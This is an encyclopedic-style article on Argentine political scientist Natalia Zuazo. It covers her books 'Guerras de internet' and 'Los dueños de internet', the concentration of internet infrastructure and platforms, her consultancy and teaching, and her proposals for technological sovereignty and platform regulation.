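# Natalia Zuazo: Argentine political scientist, journalist and technology policy consultant

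## Political science, journalism and the first book, up to 2015

Natalia Zuazo is an Argentine political scientist, journalist and technology policy consultant. She writes about power over the internet, asking who owns it, who sets its rules, and how much say citizens and governments have in either. She is best known for two books in Spanish, *Guerras de internet* ("Internet Wars", 2015) and *Los dueños de internet* ("The Owners of the Internet", 2018).

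The publication of her first book is the earliest event in her career with a firm date. In 2016 she won a Latin American prize from ESET, a computer security company. Her second book, published in 2018, is about the five companies she calls the Club of Five (Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and Amazon). Tripodi (2018) interviewed her about it for the culture magazine of the newspaper *Clarín*. By 2020 she was directing SALTO, the consultancy she founded, consulting for UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, and advising the Argentine government's department for public innovation. She has since also advised on elections and artificial intelligence.

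Zuazo earned a degree in political science at the University of Buenos Aires and a master's in journalism at Torcuato Di Tella University, a private university in the same city. The fullest account of her early career is a short biography in *Beyond shiny gadgets*, a 2020 announcement of an online course she was about to teach for the Knight Center, a journalism training centre at the University of Texas at Austin. Neither that biography nor *Polarización y redes sociales*, a La Voz newspaper article about a later book to which she contributed a chapter, gives a year for her studies.

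In her newsroom jobs, Zuazo edited online news for *Clarín*, *Perfil* and *Crítica de la Argentina*, and coordinated the digital project of *Anfibia*, a magazine of long-form reporting at the National University of San Martín. These posts have no dates in the biography either, but *Crítica de la Argentina* lasted only from 2008 to 2010, so she worked there within those years, and *Anfibia* began in 2012.

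By 2020, according to the Knight Center, she had been writing about technology and politics for more than ten years, in the Southern Cone edition of *Le Monde diplomatique*, the magazine *Brando*, the news site Infobae and *Anfibia*, among others. She therefore started around 2010 or earlier, probably while she was still editing news sites. Why she took up the subject is less clear. One guess is that her editing job led her to it, because online news depends daily on search engines, social networks and connections that other companies control, and a political scientist might well start asking about them.

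Her criticism of how other journalists cover technology is better documented. She objects to what she calls "gadget journalism", which reports each new device as if it had no history. In 2020 she considered it a grave error to begin a story about social media in the present day, since the internet was already fifty years old and social media about fifteen. Her objection was also political. Zuazo holds that being able to connect is a human right, and coverage that merely showcases new technology offers little to people who cannot connect at all. In Latin America, where access is very unequal, such coverage leaves out a large part of the story.

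### Cables, data centres and access providers

A reader of her first book needs a rough idea of what the internet is made of. Suppose someone in Buenos Aires opens a page stored in the United States. The request goes first to an access provider, the company that sells the household its connection. The provider passes it to a backbone, a network of fibre-optic cable between cities, which carries it to a landing station on the coast, where submarine cables come ashore. The request then crosses the seabed and reaches a data centre, a building full of servers (computers that store pages and send them out on request). The page returns by the same route.

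Each stage has an owner and costs money. *Internet, redes sociales y big data*, a 2020 collection by Linares, Pulleiro and colleagues, includes an interview with Zuazo. They write that companies need submarine cables, fibre networks, satellites, computers and servers to gather and process data on a large scale, along with a very large amount of electricity and workers who do both manual and intellectual jobs. They argue that people decide how to collect the data and what to do with it, which the picture of an immaterial internet tends to hide.

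The Firmina submarine cable, a Google project announced some years after Zuazo's book, runs about 13,500 kilometres from Myrtle Beach in South Carolina to Las Toninas, a seaside town in the province of Buenos Aires (Rivero, 2022, *Los cables de la red, en pocas manos*). Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes nearly 70 milliseconds to cross in one direction, however fast the household's connection is.

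This explains the interest in avoiding the crossing altogether. At an exchange point, networks connect directly and pass traffic to one another, so a message between two Argentine providers need not travel through a third company's network, perhaps abroad. A cache is a store of popular material, such as videos, that a content company keeps close to its users. CABASE, the Argentine internet chamber, runs a set of exchange points, and its president, Ariel Graizer, explained the arrangement in a 2016 presentation. Google had joined as a full member. It paid for its own two 10-gigabit links to the Buenos Aires exchange, and the members shared the cost of the traffic from its cache. They also bargained jointly with wholesalers. Average costs fell from more than 160 dollars to less than 15, by Graizer's figures. The figures have no stated unit, but the trade normally prices such capacity per megabit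 per second each month. A fall of that size matters most to small providers, who have little bargaining power alone. It also shows how far a local network may come to rely on one foreign content company, even when the arrangement suits everyone involved.

### What a platform is

The companies most people think of as "the internet" mostly work on top of this equipment. A platform is a company whose service connects two or more groups, such as buyers and sellers, and sets the terms on which they deal. Uber connects drivers with passengers and sets the fare. Google's search engine connects people looking for something, sites that want visitors and the advertisers who pay. Linares and colleagues point out that being in the middle has a second advantage, because everything the groups do there leaves a record of their behaviour and preferences that the company can keep.

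Platforms tend to grow large because of network effects, meaning that each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Ten people on a messaging service can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. The number of pairs doesn't measure value, since no user wants to talk to all the others, but it suggests why a rival with a tenth of the users has much less than a tenth of the appeal. A company may therefore accept heavy losses for years to reach that size before its rivals. Linares and colleagues cite Spotify and Uber as examples. Once established, the company can earn money from its records by selling the data or, more commonly among the largest firms, by selling advertisers the chance to reach particular kinds of people.

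Cables and platforms also share a financial history. Drawing on the Canadian writer Nick Srnicek, Linares and colleagues trace it to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors in the United States backed more than 50,000 new companies and dot-com shares rose by over 300 per cent. The crash of 2001 wiped out much of that value, but the infrastructure and software funded during the boom remained, and later firms built on them. Interest rates fell after the financial crisis of 2008, and investors seeking better returns again put money into technology companies. Public money also contributed, especially to the riskiest early projects, though the companies seldom advertise this.

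### *Guerras de internet*

Zuazo's first book appeared in the middle of that second wave of investment. She aimed, as Linares and colleagues put it, to *desnaturalizar* the network, so that readers would stop taking as a fact of nature something that people built and that companies run for money. They describe her starting point as "taking the internet down from its pedestal". The subtitle presents the book as a journey to the centre of the network, and she structures it as one, reporting from the physical places where the internet operates and asking who is in charge there.

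Reporting from physical places suits the aim because people are more likely to ask who owns a guarded building with a generator than who owns "the cloud". A reader who has followed a cable to the beach can ask who laid it and what they charge for its use, which are ordinary political questions that need no training in engineering. The method is less effective at showing who controls attention, because much of a platform's power lies in software, such as ranking formulas, that decides what each user sees and that a reporter cannot visit.

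The third chapter is about who owns the internet besides Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook. It opens with iPlan, an Argentine telecommunications company. El Cronista's *iPlan busca una respuesta del Gobierno para dar telefonía móvil* portrays the firm as an underdog, conceived in Paris and financed in New York, whose three founding partners set out to compete with monopolies in the centres of Argentina's main cities. The newspaper interviewed two of them, Pablo Saubidet and Daniel Nofal, at a data centre in Parque Patricios, the technology district of Buenos Aires. Some time after 2016, they were still waiting for the government to write rules that would let more companies compete, and they found the market more concentrated than before.

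A small provider like that is a good place to study the question because it deals with the bigger owners every day. In Argentina those owners go back to 1990, when the government privatised the state telephone company, ENTel, and two firms, Telecom and Telefónica, took its place. In June 2017, two years after Zuazo's book came out, Telecom and the cable company Cablevisión announced a merger. Komissarov and Sánchez Narvarte (2018), in *Convergencia tecnológica y concentración mediática*, calculated that the combined firm would hold 55 per cent of the country's broadband connections, 39 per cent of its fixed telephone lines and 33 per cent of its mobile lines.

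Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The merged firm's broadband share alone contributes 3,025 to that index, and competition authorities in the United States treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The index may understate the concentration, since households can only buy from providers whose cables reach their street, and many places have one or two. In February 2025 Telecom's owners bought Telefónica's Argentine business, which reunited the two successors of ENTel after 35 years.

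Zuckerberg's fame obscures the answer to the chapter's question. The companies that control access to the network in Argentina are largely telephone and cable companies, whose power comes from wires and old licences and owes little to Silicon Valley. Facebook and Google still matter as sources of traffic. El Cronista's *Fin al internet que todos conocemos* puts streaming of audio and video at 92 per cent of the country's internet traffic, and an engineer it quotes names Meta (Facebook's parent company), Google, Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon as the largest sources of traffic in 2021.

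The two groups have opposed interests, and net neutrality regulates the conflict by requiring access providers to treat all content alike, whatever its origin or purpose. Without it, a provider could slow down a rival's video service or charge the busiest sites a fee, which some providers have proposed as a "Google tax". Argentina wrote the principle into articles 56 and 57 of Law 27.078, known as Argentina Digital, which Congress passed in December 2014, shortly before *Guerras de internet* appeared. The law covers telecommunications but not audiovisual media, an awkward division because nearly all the country's traffic is sound and pictures. Net neutrality also does not address how many companies a household can choose from.

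The state also owns network infrastructure, which counts against any account in which a few private companies own everything. ARSAT (2023), the national telecommunications company, describes its federal fibre-optic network, begun in 2010, as the most extensive backbone in Argentina. It builds where the large private operators have little or no presence and sells capacity wholesale, at a uniform price, for others to resell. Someone still has to run the last stretch to each house, which may not be profitable in a poor or thinly populated area.

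Zuazo returned to these matters in 2020, when Linares and colleagues interviewed her during the pandemic. She said that internet penetration was still at 30 per cent in provinces such as Formosa and Chaco (she did not specify whether of homes or of people), and that more technology there would be a very good thing. But she did not accept that technology leads to progress by itself, and she wanted governments to decide at the outset which personal data a new system would use and where they would store it. She criticised the Cambiemos government, in office from 2015 to 2019, for buying storage abroad without, in her view, finding out whether the country had its own. She had no doubt that the state could do the work with ARSAT's facilities and officials who trusted the public administration. She conceded that this might cost more at first but said it would be cheaper in the long run. She gave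 no figures for that, and any saving would depend on how well the state ran the service.

Her example of the harm caused by neglect was Conectar Igualdad, a state programme that gave laptops to secondary school pupils. She thought it had worked best when the social security agency delivered the laptops and the education ministry handled only the teaching. Later governments let it lapse. When schools closed in 2020, officials had to hand out printed booklets to children who would not have needed them if they had had working computers at home.

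## The argument of Los dueños de internet, 2018

In *Guerras de internet*, Zuazo looked for the people who own the internet's cables. *Los dueños de internet*, published three years later, is about the Club of Five (*Club de los Cinco*), companies whose services run over those cables. Zuazo asks whether a country can avoid depending on them without falling into underdevelopment. Apple and Amazon belong to the Club but don't get their own chapters, while Uber gets one despite being outside it, so the name refers more to a type of company than to a fixed list.

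Zuazo puts only part of the blame on the companies, which make money for their investors as any company does. Governments hold them up as a model, and users give them their time and data.

### From thousands of networks to a few companies

The opening chapter, *De la utopía al monopolio* ("From Utopia to Monopoly"), begins by claiming that, as the reader starts the book, half the people in the world are connected to the services of one of the five companies. Zuazo writes that half of all internet traffic was spread over hundreds of thousands of sites in 2007, but came from thirty-five companies by 2014. The five had serious rivals as they grew (Google had Yahoo and AltaVista, Facebook had MySpace, Amazon had eBay), but moved well ahead of them in the next few years.

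The traffic figures almost certainly go back to Craig Labovitz, an American network engineer who measures traffic from inside internet providers. In *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic*, Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues (2010) analysed more than 200 exabytes of traffic, measured at 110 operators over two years. In slides on the same study, Labovitz (2010) attributed half of content in 2007 to thousands of networks, and half of all traffic in 2009 to 150. A news summary from the time, the Benton Institute's *30 Companies Control One Third of All Internet Traffic*, gives the 2007 figure as more than 5,000 companies. Zuazo's "hundreds of thousands" is therefore about forty times too high, or it counts websites, and one network can host many of them.

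The later figure has a different problem, which is that the book presents an American figure for busy hours as a figure for the whole world. In *Statement of Craig Labovitz, PhD*, Labovitz (2014) told a committee of the United States Congress that thirty companies contributed more than half of the country's traffic during prime time. The slides in Labovitz (2016), *The New Internet*, give thirty-five as the number of networks that produced half of consumer traffic in North America in May 2013.

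She is right about the direction. By 2016, on Labovitz's count, ten networks produced 70 per cent of North American consumer traffic. But it is less clear what traffic measures. Most of it is video, so Netflix accounts for a large share and a bank for almost none, and Labovitz (2019), in *Internet Traffic 2009-2019*, warned his audience that traffic is not a financial indicator. Much of the change also comes from content delivery networks, which store copies of other people's pages close to readers. A newspaper that moves its site from its own machine to one of these networks is no longer counted separately, even though it is as independent as before.

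The Internet Society's *Market Concentration* uses the index of squared market shares, on which the Telecom merger scored so high. It reports a score of only 278 for the hosting of all websites, but 2,752 for the servers that look up the addresses of the thousand most popular ones. The web still has a great many publishers, who depend on far fewer intermediaries. Tripodi wrote in the introduction to his interview with Zuazo that the thirty-five companies had since shrunk to just the five, but none of Labovitz's counts supports this.

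Zuazo has better evidence in her third chapter, *Google y el monopolio de los datos* ("Google and the Data Monopoly"), with figures that measure money and cover the companies her argument is about. In 2012 Apple, Microsoft and Google ranked first, fourth and fourteenth among the world's most valuable companies. Five years later the Club held the top five places. She also reports that Google and Facebook took 85% of digital advertising spending.

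Her opening claim about half the world conflicts with another of her figures. Eight pages later she writes that 57 per cent of the world has no connection, which leaves 43 per cent online. In a footnote she gives the number offline as 4.2 billion in December 2017. But 4.2 billion is 57 per cent of about 7.4 billion, the world's population around 2015, so the figure was probably out of date and the true share online somewhat higher. Even so, half of humanity could not have been using the five at one moment. She uses the fraction again when she writes that the old empires ruled half the world's people and the Club controls half of our daily actions. She offers no measurement of daily actions, and seems to have taken the number from the comparison with empire.

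### Why users and data matter more than software

To explain how the five grew, Zuazo argues that software has become a commodity because programmers are cheap and available almost anywhere. A rival can write a similar program but cannot easily bring over the original's users or their data. The value of a platform therefore lies in its users and their data, which the company uses to build detailed profiles so it can sell them more services.

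Costs, like network effects, concentrate the market. To sell more nights, Hyatt has to build more rooms, while Airbnb only needs another person to list a flat, which costs it almost nothing. A platform's income can therefore grow much faster than its expenses, and the market ends up with one or two winners. The winners then add services around their original one, as eBay, Amazon and the Argentine company MercadoLibre did with their own payment systems.

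Zuazo thinks Standard Oil is a poor model for understanding Google. The old monopolies owned wells and factories, the means of production, while platforms own what she calls the "means of connection". She argues that platforms dominate because people choose them, but adds that the choice can be close to compulsory, for example when someone in Buenos Aires uses MercadoPago to top up a travel card.

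This fits Google and Facebook well, but the rest of the Club less well. Zuazo says that advertising linked to searches brought in 89 per cent of Google's revenue. Apple, by contrast, mostly sells devices, and she acknowledges that it charges more and protects its users' data better. She also says that Microsoft built its business on indispensable products that people would pay for all their lives.

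In the Google chapter she also seems undecided about what is scarce. She writes that each additional piece of data is worth less than the last, and that profit now comes from the algorithms that analyse it. A few pages later she writes that the algorithms and fast chips would be nothing without the data. Both can be true, since each is of little use without the other, but a government would need to know which one rivals lack. Forcing Google to share its data would open the market if rivals lack data, but would do much less if they lack engineers and computing power.

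### The comparison with empire

As a schoolgirl Zuazo used to look at the map of Africa above the blackboard and wonder why the borders were so straight. Her answer takes up several pages of the first chapter. Between 1876 and 1915 a handful of powers divided Africa and much of Asia among themselves. Western powers had held 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, and by 1914 they controlled 80 per cent. (She adds that no independent state remained outside Europe and the Americas, which is wrong: Ethiopia and Siam kept their independence, and Japan was itself one of the powers on her list.)

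She finds the same elements today. A few owners have a technological lead, need a raw material and have outgrown their home market. The empires took rubber from the Congo and tin from Asia, and the Club takes data. British merchants dreamed of selling a box of nails to each of 300 million Chinese. Mark Zuckerberg, she writes, thought the same way about everyone who was not yet online, and launched Free Basics, which offers people in poor countries a free but limited internet connection that includes Facebook. The empires justified themselves by appealing to civilisation, and the Club appeals to technological progress.

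Zuazo sees differences between the Club and the empires. She says the Club reached the top without violence and rules more efficiently as a result. She also says the empires barely changed how most of their subjects lived, whereas now everyone dreams of an iPhone. Her third contrast, that the imperial powers fought over profits while the giants of Silicon Valley are joining forces, is weaker. In her Google chapter, she describes those companies competing to sell voice assistants and Google taking schools from Microsoft.

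In *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, the Argentine communication scholars Segura and Waisbord (2019) argue that the comparison with colonialism is too weak without the violence. They consider colonialism unthinkable without the seizure of land and people by physical force, and companies do not use armies to enforce their terms of service. They prefer plainer terms such as "data extractivism". They were responding to Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who had built a theory on the existing term "data colonialism", but their objection applies equally to Zuazo.

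They also argue that a system meant to extract data from everyone would have connected everyone, yet in 2015 only 54.4 per cent of Latin Americans used the internet, and the spread of access had favoured the better off. Companies instead pick the populations that interest them and ignore the rest, which adds another form of exclusion in a very unequal region. This is a stronger objection to Zuazo than the point about violence, because the 57 per cent offline are prominent in her book and the comparison does not obviously account for them. Free Basics is her best answer, since in that case a company did try to reach people who were offline.

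Defenders of the colonial comparison reply that critics are comparing the wrong thing. Mejias (2019), in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, sets aside the form of European colonialism and looks at its historical function, which was to dispossess. He argues that companies now appropriate human life through data, as colonisers took resources and labour. In a later interview with LSE, he granted that there was no brutal physical violence but still saw continuities that should cause alarm. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, go further and treat data extraction as an actual land grab that may lay the foundations of a new kind of capitalism, as the colonial one did.

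The comparison with colonialism is weakened by a difference between land and data. A farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, but a person whose searches Google has recorded can still search. That person loses control over the record and a share of the income from it, which is a real loss but closer to an unfair contract than to conquest. The comparison also needs a colony and a mother country, but Google records people in California as thoroughly as people in Córdoba. Couldry and Mejias report a related objection from Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, that loose talk of colonialism turns formerly colonised countries into mere victims with no power to act. This objection hardly applies to Zuazo, since she wrote the book to persuade citizens and governments that they can act.

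### Finance, faith and the entrepreneur

Zuazo argues that what she calls technological neo-imperialism rests on financial capital, techno-optimism, and the belief that entrepreneurs should take over work that belongs to the state.

Investors' money lets platforms grow quickly, and the companies then send their profits to tax havens. Zuazo connects this to inequality by noting that eight billionaires own as much as the poorer half of humanity, and that four of them made their money in technology. This shows how much of the largest fortunes is in technology, but not that platforms made other people poorer. She also concedes that technology helped to raise average life expectancy, which rose by five years between 2000 and 2015. She compares the combined 2016 revenue of four of the companies with the GDP of whole countries, which makes the companies look bigger than they are, because revenue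 counts all sales while GDP counts only the value added at each stage.

Zuazo argues that so few people object because of techno-optimism, the belief that more technology brings progress by itself. A government that holds this belief buys technology first and measures the damage later, because it sees falling behind as the one unforgivable mistake. Zuazo quotes company founders who call online shopping and cloud computing "democratising", and Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, who considers the main technological trends inevitable whether people want them or not. She also finds it odd that people who distrust central planning by governments seem untroubled when a company plans a whole market by algorithm.

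The cult of the entrepreneur also took hold in Argentina, where Mauricio Macri, the president who led the Cambiemos government, campaigned on making the country "a nation of 40 million entrepreneurs". Zuazo counters with the work of the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who showed that public money paid for the technologies behind the iPhone's smart features, including the internet, GPS and the touch screen. There is good evidence that states have taken large risks on new technology and can do so again, which is all Zuazo's argument requires. It doesn't show that a ministry could have designed the phone.

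### Microsoft, schools and a formula for teachers

Zuazo uses education as an example of a company selling a problem along with its solution. She argues that Microsoft built an empire of knowledge by disparaging public schools and promoting "autonomous", playful and personalised learning in their place. As Tripodi summarises the argument, a school that wants to progress must innovate, innovation comes with technology, and Microsoft has technology to sell.

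The commercial motive is easy to believe. In 2020 Zuazo still described Microsoft to Linares and colleagues as closely tied to the education business. It is harder to establish whether the company damaged the standing of public schools, because politicians were blaming schools and teachers for poor results anyway. Zuazo describes one such case in detail at the start of her Google chapter.

Officials in Washington had concluded that children were not learning because their teachers were bad. The schools chief, Michelle Rhee, brought in the consultancy Mathematica Policy Research, and the result was IMPACT, a system that scored teachers so that the city could dismiss the lowest-ranked. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, had excellent reviews from her head teacher and from parents, but in 2011 she got a very low score and lost her job along with about 200 others. Half the score depended on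 her pupils' results in language and mathematics. Nobody could tell her how the formula worked when she asked.

Zuazo takes the case from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and draws several objections from it. One is that a class has too few pupils for a reliable average. If three pupils in a class of 25 each do 20 points worse because of a family crisis, the class average drops by 2.4 points, perhaps enough for the teacher to lose the job. An average over 25 pupils varies by chance ten times as much as an average over 2,500. Another objection is that the system could never detect its own mistakes, because the city dismissed the teachers it rated as bad and the dismissals then counted as proof that it worked.

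She also writes that IMPACT ignored pupils' social background and so punished teachers in poor districts, but Mathematica's value-added model did take background into account. It predicted each pupil's result from earlier results and circumstances such as poverty, then attributed any difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher. This removed part of the advantage of teaching in a rich neighbourhood, but it could make a teacher seem to have failed if the previous year's marks were too high. Wysocki suspected that something like this had happened to her.

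A public authority ordered IMPACT from a contractor that was not one of the five companies, so the case is weak evidence about monopoly. It is much better evidence for Zuazo's complaint about techno-optimism, because officials trusted a number that a computer had produced. Later in the same chapter, Sebastián Uchitel, a computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires, tells her that even specialists find it very hard to work out why a trained neural network makes a mistake. Nobody has a plain explanation of a neural network to publish, whereas Washington could have published and explained IMPACT's formula.

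### Facebook and the filter bubble

Zuazo turns from work to opinion when she discusses Facebook. The company uses secret algorithms to choose what each person sees, and she argues that the result is a filter bubble, Eli Pariser's term for the narrowed view of the world people get when algorithms show them what they already like. She asks what would happen if we removed everything we don't like from our lives. She worries that citizens would vote based on a selection of information that a few people control and nobody else can inspect.

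Two years later, Zuazo had changed her view somewhat. She told Linares and colleagues that the idea of filter bubbles still explained a good deal, and cited the political scientist Ernesto Calvo's comparison of social networks to gated communities. She also drew on the researcher Natalia Aruguete's point that bubbles have leaders, since some accounts have far more influence than others. But she found the concept "a bit passive" on its own. Aruguete and Calvo had studied the Twitter debate on legalising abortion in Argentina, and Zuazo thought their work showed that patient organising from below can break through the filters. She also thought individuals could live with the algorithm and break it a little now and then.

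Zuazo's later position, that people can burst the bubble, is a sensible revision, though the evidence for it comes from a large and disciplined movement, and someone scrolling alone has no such support. Tasențe's review of the research, *Comprendiendo la dinámica de las burbujas de filtros*, finds scholars divided. Some are more sceptical than Zuazo and regard filter bubbles as marginal or unproven, while others find that recommendations do keep users among content that confirms their beliefs. If the sceptics are right, there was never much of a bubble to burst, and a Facebook user who sees only one side has mostly chosen to.

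### The Club of Five in 2026

Zuazo doubted that the United States would restrain its own companies. At the time, the boldest move had come from the European Commission, which fined Google about 2.7 billion dollars in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. She was too pessimistic about American authorities, who have since taken Google, Facebook's parent Meta, Amazon and Apple to court, but she was closer to right about the outcome. Federal judges ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search (August 2024) and in parts of the advertising market (April 2025). But in September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to make Google sell its browser, and two months later another judge found that Meta held no monopoly in social networking.

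Users have largely stayed with the five companies. In a ranking of the most popular internet services of 2025 by Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, the five owned every service in the top ten except TikTok. According to AppLogic Networks' *The Internet Phenomena Report* (2025), the five together with Netflix, Disney and TikTok accounted for more than half of web traffic.

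Her argument has aged worst on artificial intelligence. She wrote in 2018 that Google's store of data gave it such a lead that nobody could compete. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in 2022 with no search engine or social network to draw on, and by 2026 it and Anthropic were making models as strong as Google's. Nvidia, which designs chips, became the first company worth five trillion dollars in October 2025, which counts against the view that physical things no longer decide who dominates. OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent of the Club, however. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and both startups rent much of their computing power from the firms they compete with.

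## SALTO, teaching and proposals for regulating platforms, from 2018

After describing the power of the largest platforms in *Los dueños de internet*, Zuazo turned to working on what to do about it, as a consultant and a teacher of journalists. The founding date of SALTO is uncertain. When Tripodi interviewed her in July 2018, she called herself a researcher and digital consultant but didn't name a firm. By January 2020 she was signing her work as director of "Salto, Agencia Tecnopolítica".

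She used that title in an article for political campaigners that gives a good idea of the agency's early work. In *¿Cómo profesionalizar una campaña digital?*, Zuazo (2020) tells candidates to appoint a head of digital strategy who knows politics, journalism and the technical tools, instead of leaving "the networks" to a few junior staff. The team should find out what voters watch, share and laugh at, including things unrelated to politics, and plan its posts on a weekly calendar, much as editors used to plan a printed newspaper. She rules out buying followers and thinks a campaign that never answers messages is wasting its money.

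Some of this is hard to reconcile with her books. She advises campaigns to offer public works to voters who care about public works and culture to those who care about culture, which is close to the sorting of people by taste that worried her about Facebook. She would probably answer that a candidate who stays off the platforms loses to one who uses them, but that also shows how much politicians depend on the platforms.

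Descriptions of the agency changed between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the Knight Center called it an agency for technological communication and innovation that worked with governments and organisations. Linares and colleagues added digital analytics and described its aim as politicising technology to bring about social change. Müller (2025) called it a "digital transformation consultancy" in *AI, Elections and Disinformation in Latin America*, an October podcast episode with Zuazo as the guest. The new label suggests a move from campaign messages to advice on how institutions adopt technology, which fits her other work in those years. However, none of the descriptions names a client, so the agency's work may have changed less than the label suggests.

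### Courses for journalists

Zuazo's teaching grew out of a manual on technology journalism that UNESCO asked her to write. She turned it into a free online course, which the Knight Center ran from 27 July to 23 August 2020, with the science journalist Federico Kukso as her assistant. The first week covered how to find subjects that other reporters leave out, the second the internet's infrastructure and its privatisation, the third how companies make money from personal data, and the last computer security. The middle weeks follow the order of her two books. The Knight Center's course website hosts two chapters of *Los dueños de internet*, probably as reading for students.

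A year later she taught shorter workshops for UNESCO, with two three-hour sessions for journalists in Uruguay and Paraguay in July 2021 and two for Costa Rica in August. According to the announcement, reprinted in India Education Diary as *Capacity building in Latin America*, participants would work on their own stories and continue with the teachers' help until publication. Both announcements predate the teaching, so they can't show how much it changed the students' writing.

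In 2020 Zuazo told Linares and colleagues that hardly anyone outside a few civil society organisations minded when a city added facial recognition to its cameras. The head of the Buenos Aires city government had won election after promising ten thousand such cameras in his campaign. She compared data scandals to environmental damage, which frightens people for a while but continues until someone changes something. In her view, a scandal has lasting effects only if it leads to a data protection law, a penalty or a revision of the companies' terms.

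### Public alternatives and technological sovereignty

Zuazo told Tripodi that people who dislike a platform have far less choice than people who dislike a piece of clothing, so she wants the state to create alternatives. This is hardest where network effects are strongest, because a public social network would start with no users. It is much easier for services that people can use even if their friends don't, such as data storage, and the government can supply the first customers by moving its own offices to the public service. She thinks the state's role in culture is to provide funding. Books, art and film have always needed subsidies, she says, and a country that worries about Netflix should also look at its own cultural policy.

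Zuazo's model of technological sovereignty, the ability of a state or city to choose, run and control the technology it depends on, was Barcelona. As she described it in 2018, companies with public contracts there had to share the user data they stored, so that the public authorities could decide how to use it and take charge of privacy. If a firm runs a city's bicycle hire, for example, such a clause gives the city its own record of where and when people ride. The city can then plan cycle lanes without asking the firm for data, and change contractor without losing the history. Otherwise, rivals bidding for the next contract would start without that data. Because the city sets these terms as a customer, it may not need a new law, but the clause does not cover companies that serve residents without a city contract, such as a search engine.

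Parts of her account are doubtful. She said the policies had been running for about five years, but Ada Colau, the mayor most associated with them, took office only in June 2015. She also said companies could not cut off telephone or wifi services when users had trouble paying. The best-known protection of this kind, a Catalan law of 2015, covers water, gas and electricity.

The data clause also moves information about residents from a company to a government, and Zuazo is wary of governments too. In 2020 she expected the pandemic to start new arguments about how far states could use technology to watch citizens. She can hold both positions if a strong law limits what officials may do with the records, and Argentina's data protection law dates from 2000, before Facebook existed.

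Her next proposal came from a complaint about how Argentina supports new technology companies. She said the state acted as a mentor, giving a few successful ideas some help but not staying with them, so it had no say in the projects that did well or in the dismissals at those that did badly. She wanted free software and hardware, or at least designs that others could replicate. Free software comes with a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and share the code. A province that paid for a hospital appointment system on those terms could share it with another province, which would pay only to install, adapt and maintain it.

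By the reasoning in Zuazo's book, free software would do little to weaken the Club of Five, because their rivals lack users and data more than code. The stronger arguments for free software are that it saves public money when many offices need the same thing, and that it lets outsiders check how a system works, which Washington's teachers could not do.

Storing public data with ARSAT is the most practical of these ideas, and Zuazo set out the steps for Linares and colleagues. The innovation secretariat, which then oversaw ARSAT, would make the capacity available and tell other public bodies about it. Trained staff would then guide them in storing and processing their data. She thought the main thing missing was a decision, "as simple and as difficult as that". Argentina would gain more direct control over its records, though it would still rely on foreign chips and probably on foreign software.

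There is good reason to doubt the long-run savings she expects, because Amazon and Microsoft spread the cost of their data centres over customers around the world, while ARSAT mostly serves one country. But a ministry with no other supplier has to accept whatever price it is given, so some public capacity would improve its bargaining position even if most of the data stayed with private companies. ARSAT is probably the better choice for sensitive records but not for routine ones, though only actual prices could settle the question.

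Others doubt that the state could run such a service well. In Ramos's *Argentina en Internet* (2022), Emiliano Suaya, then in charge of the country's official gazette and internet domain names, offers some evidence that it can. He reports that the gazette's website had nearly 73 million visits during the pandemic, with more than 1.3 million on one day, or about 15 a second. But Suaya was praising his own office, and publishing decrees is much easier than keeping medical records secure. The fate of Conectar Igualdad also suggests that a later government may not maintain a service that works.

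### More technology for the provinces, with safeguards

Although Zuazo criticizes technology companies, she wants more technology in poorly connected provinces such as Formosa and Chaco, with safeguards for personal data settled first. That order makes sense, because an office that has already put its records in one company's system will find it expensive to leave. She also saw the pandemic as a chance for Argentine internet providers to invest better, and said that some firms with a great deal of digital marketing had proved unable to cope.

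Suaya put the share of Argentines online at 80 per cent, against 72 per cent for Latin America, but the national average hides the problem she was describing. He strongly defended Decree 690 of 2020, which made internet access an essential public service and gave the regulator power over prices. Price controls help a family that already has a cable outside the door, but they may hurt a poor village without one, since a company has less reason to lay a cable if it cannot charge enough to recover the cost. The state would then have to build the line or subsidise it. Javier Milei's government repealed the decree in April 2024.

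### Taxing platforms like other firms

Zuazo told Tripodi that some people blame a government's money troubles on spending too much, and others on collecting too little. She takes the second view, and regards tax avoidance as the main way technology companies deepen inequality. Two years later she told Linares and colleagues that the companies should pay tax under the same general law as any other business. She said that Facebook paid more tax locally than Google did, and that Uber and the delivery apps were less regulated than either.

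She attributed Facebook's position to the spread of rules on electoral advertising. This seems to confuse disclosure with taxation, since a rule that makes Facebook disclose who paid for an advertisement does not raise any tax.

Equal treatment is also hard to arrange because the ordinary rules on company profits, even when applied equally to everyone, depend heavily on where a firm is established. If a shop in Rosario buys 100 dollars of online advertising from a company's affiliate in a low-tax country, and the company's Argentine office records only a small fee for promoting the service, Argentina can tax the profit on that fee but little of the rest.

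A government that wants more can tax the platform's local sales instead of its profit. But a sales tax also falls on companies that are losing money, and companies can pass it on, as Google did in 2020 when it added a surcharge to advertisers' bills in Britain, Austria and Turkey. The tax also carries a diplomatic risk, since most of the companies are American. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025 under pressure from the United States. A country of Argentina's size would find it even harder to resist such pressure alone, so Zuazo's demand probably depends on an international agreement.

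### Co-regulation of content

In 2019 Zuazo contributed to a document on freedom of expression and large internet platforms by OBSERVACOM, a Latin American observatory of media regulation. Summarising its argument for Linares and colleagues the following year, she said that the platforms propose to regulate themselves, with their own teams reviewing content, so the companies alone decide the rules for information that much of the public relies on. She said they call themselves social networks or news media, whichever suits them at the time. Because they act as media, she argues, they should not set the rules alone. She wants public bodies, universities and civil society organisations to take part, with care and country by country, because each country already has its own media law.

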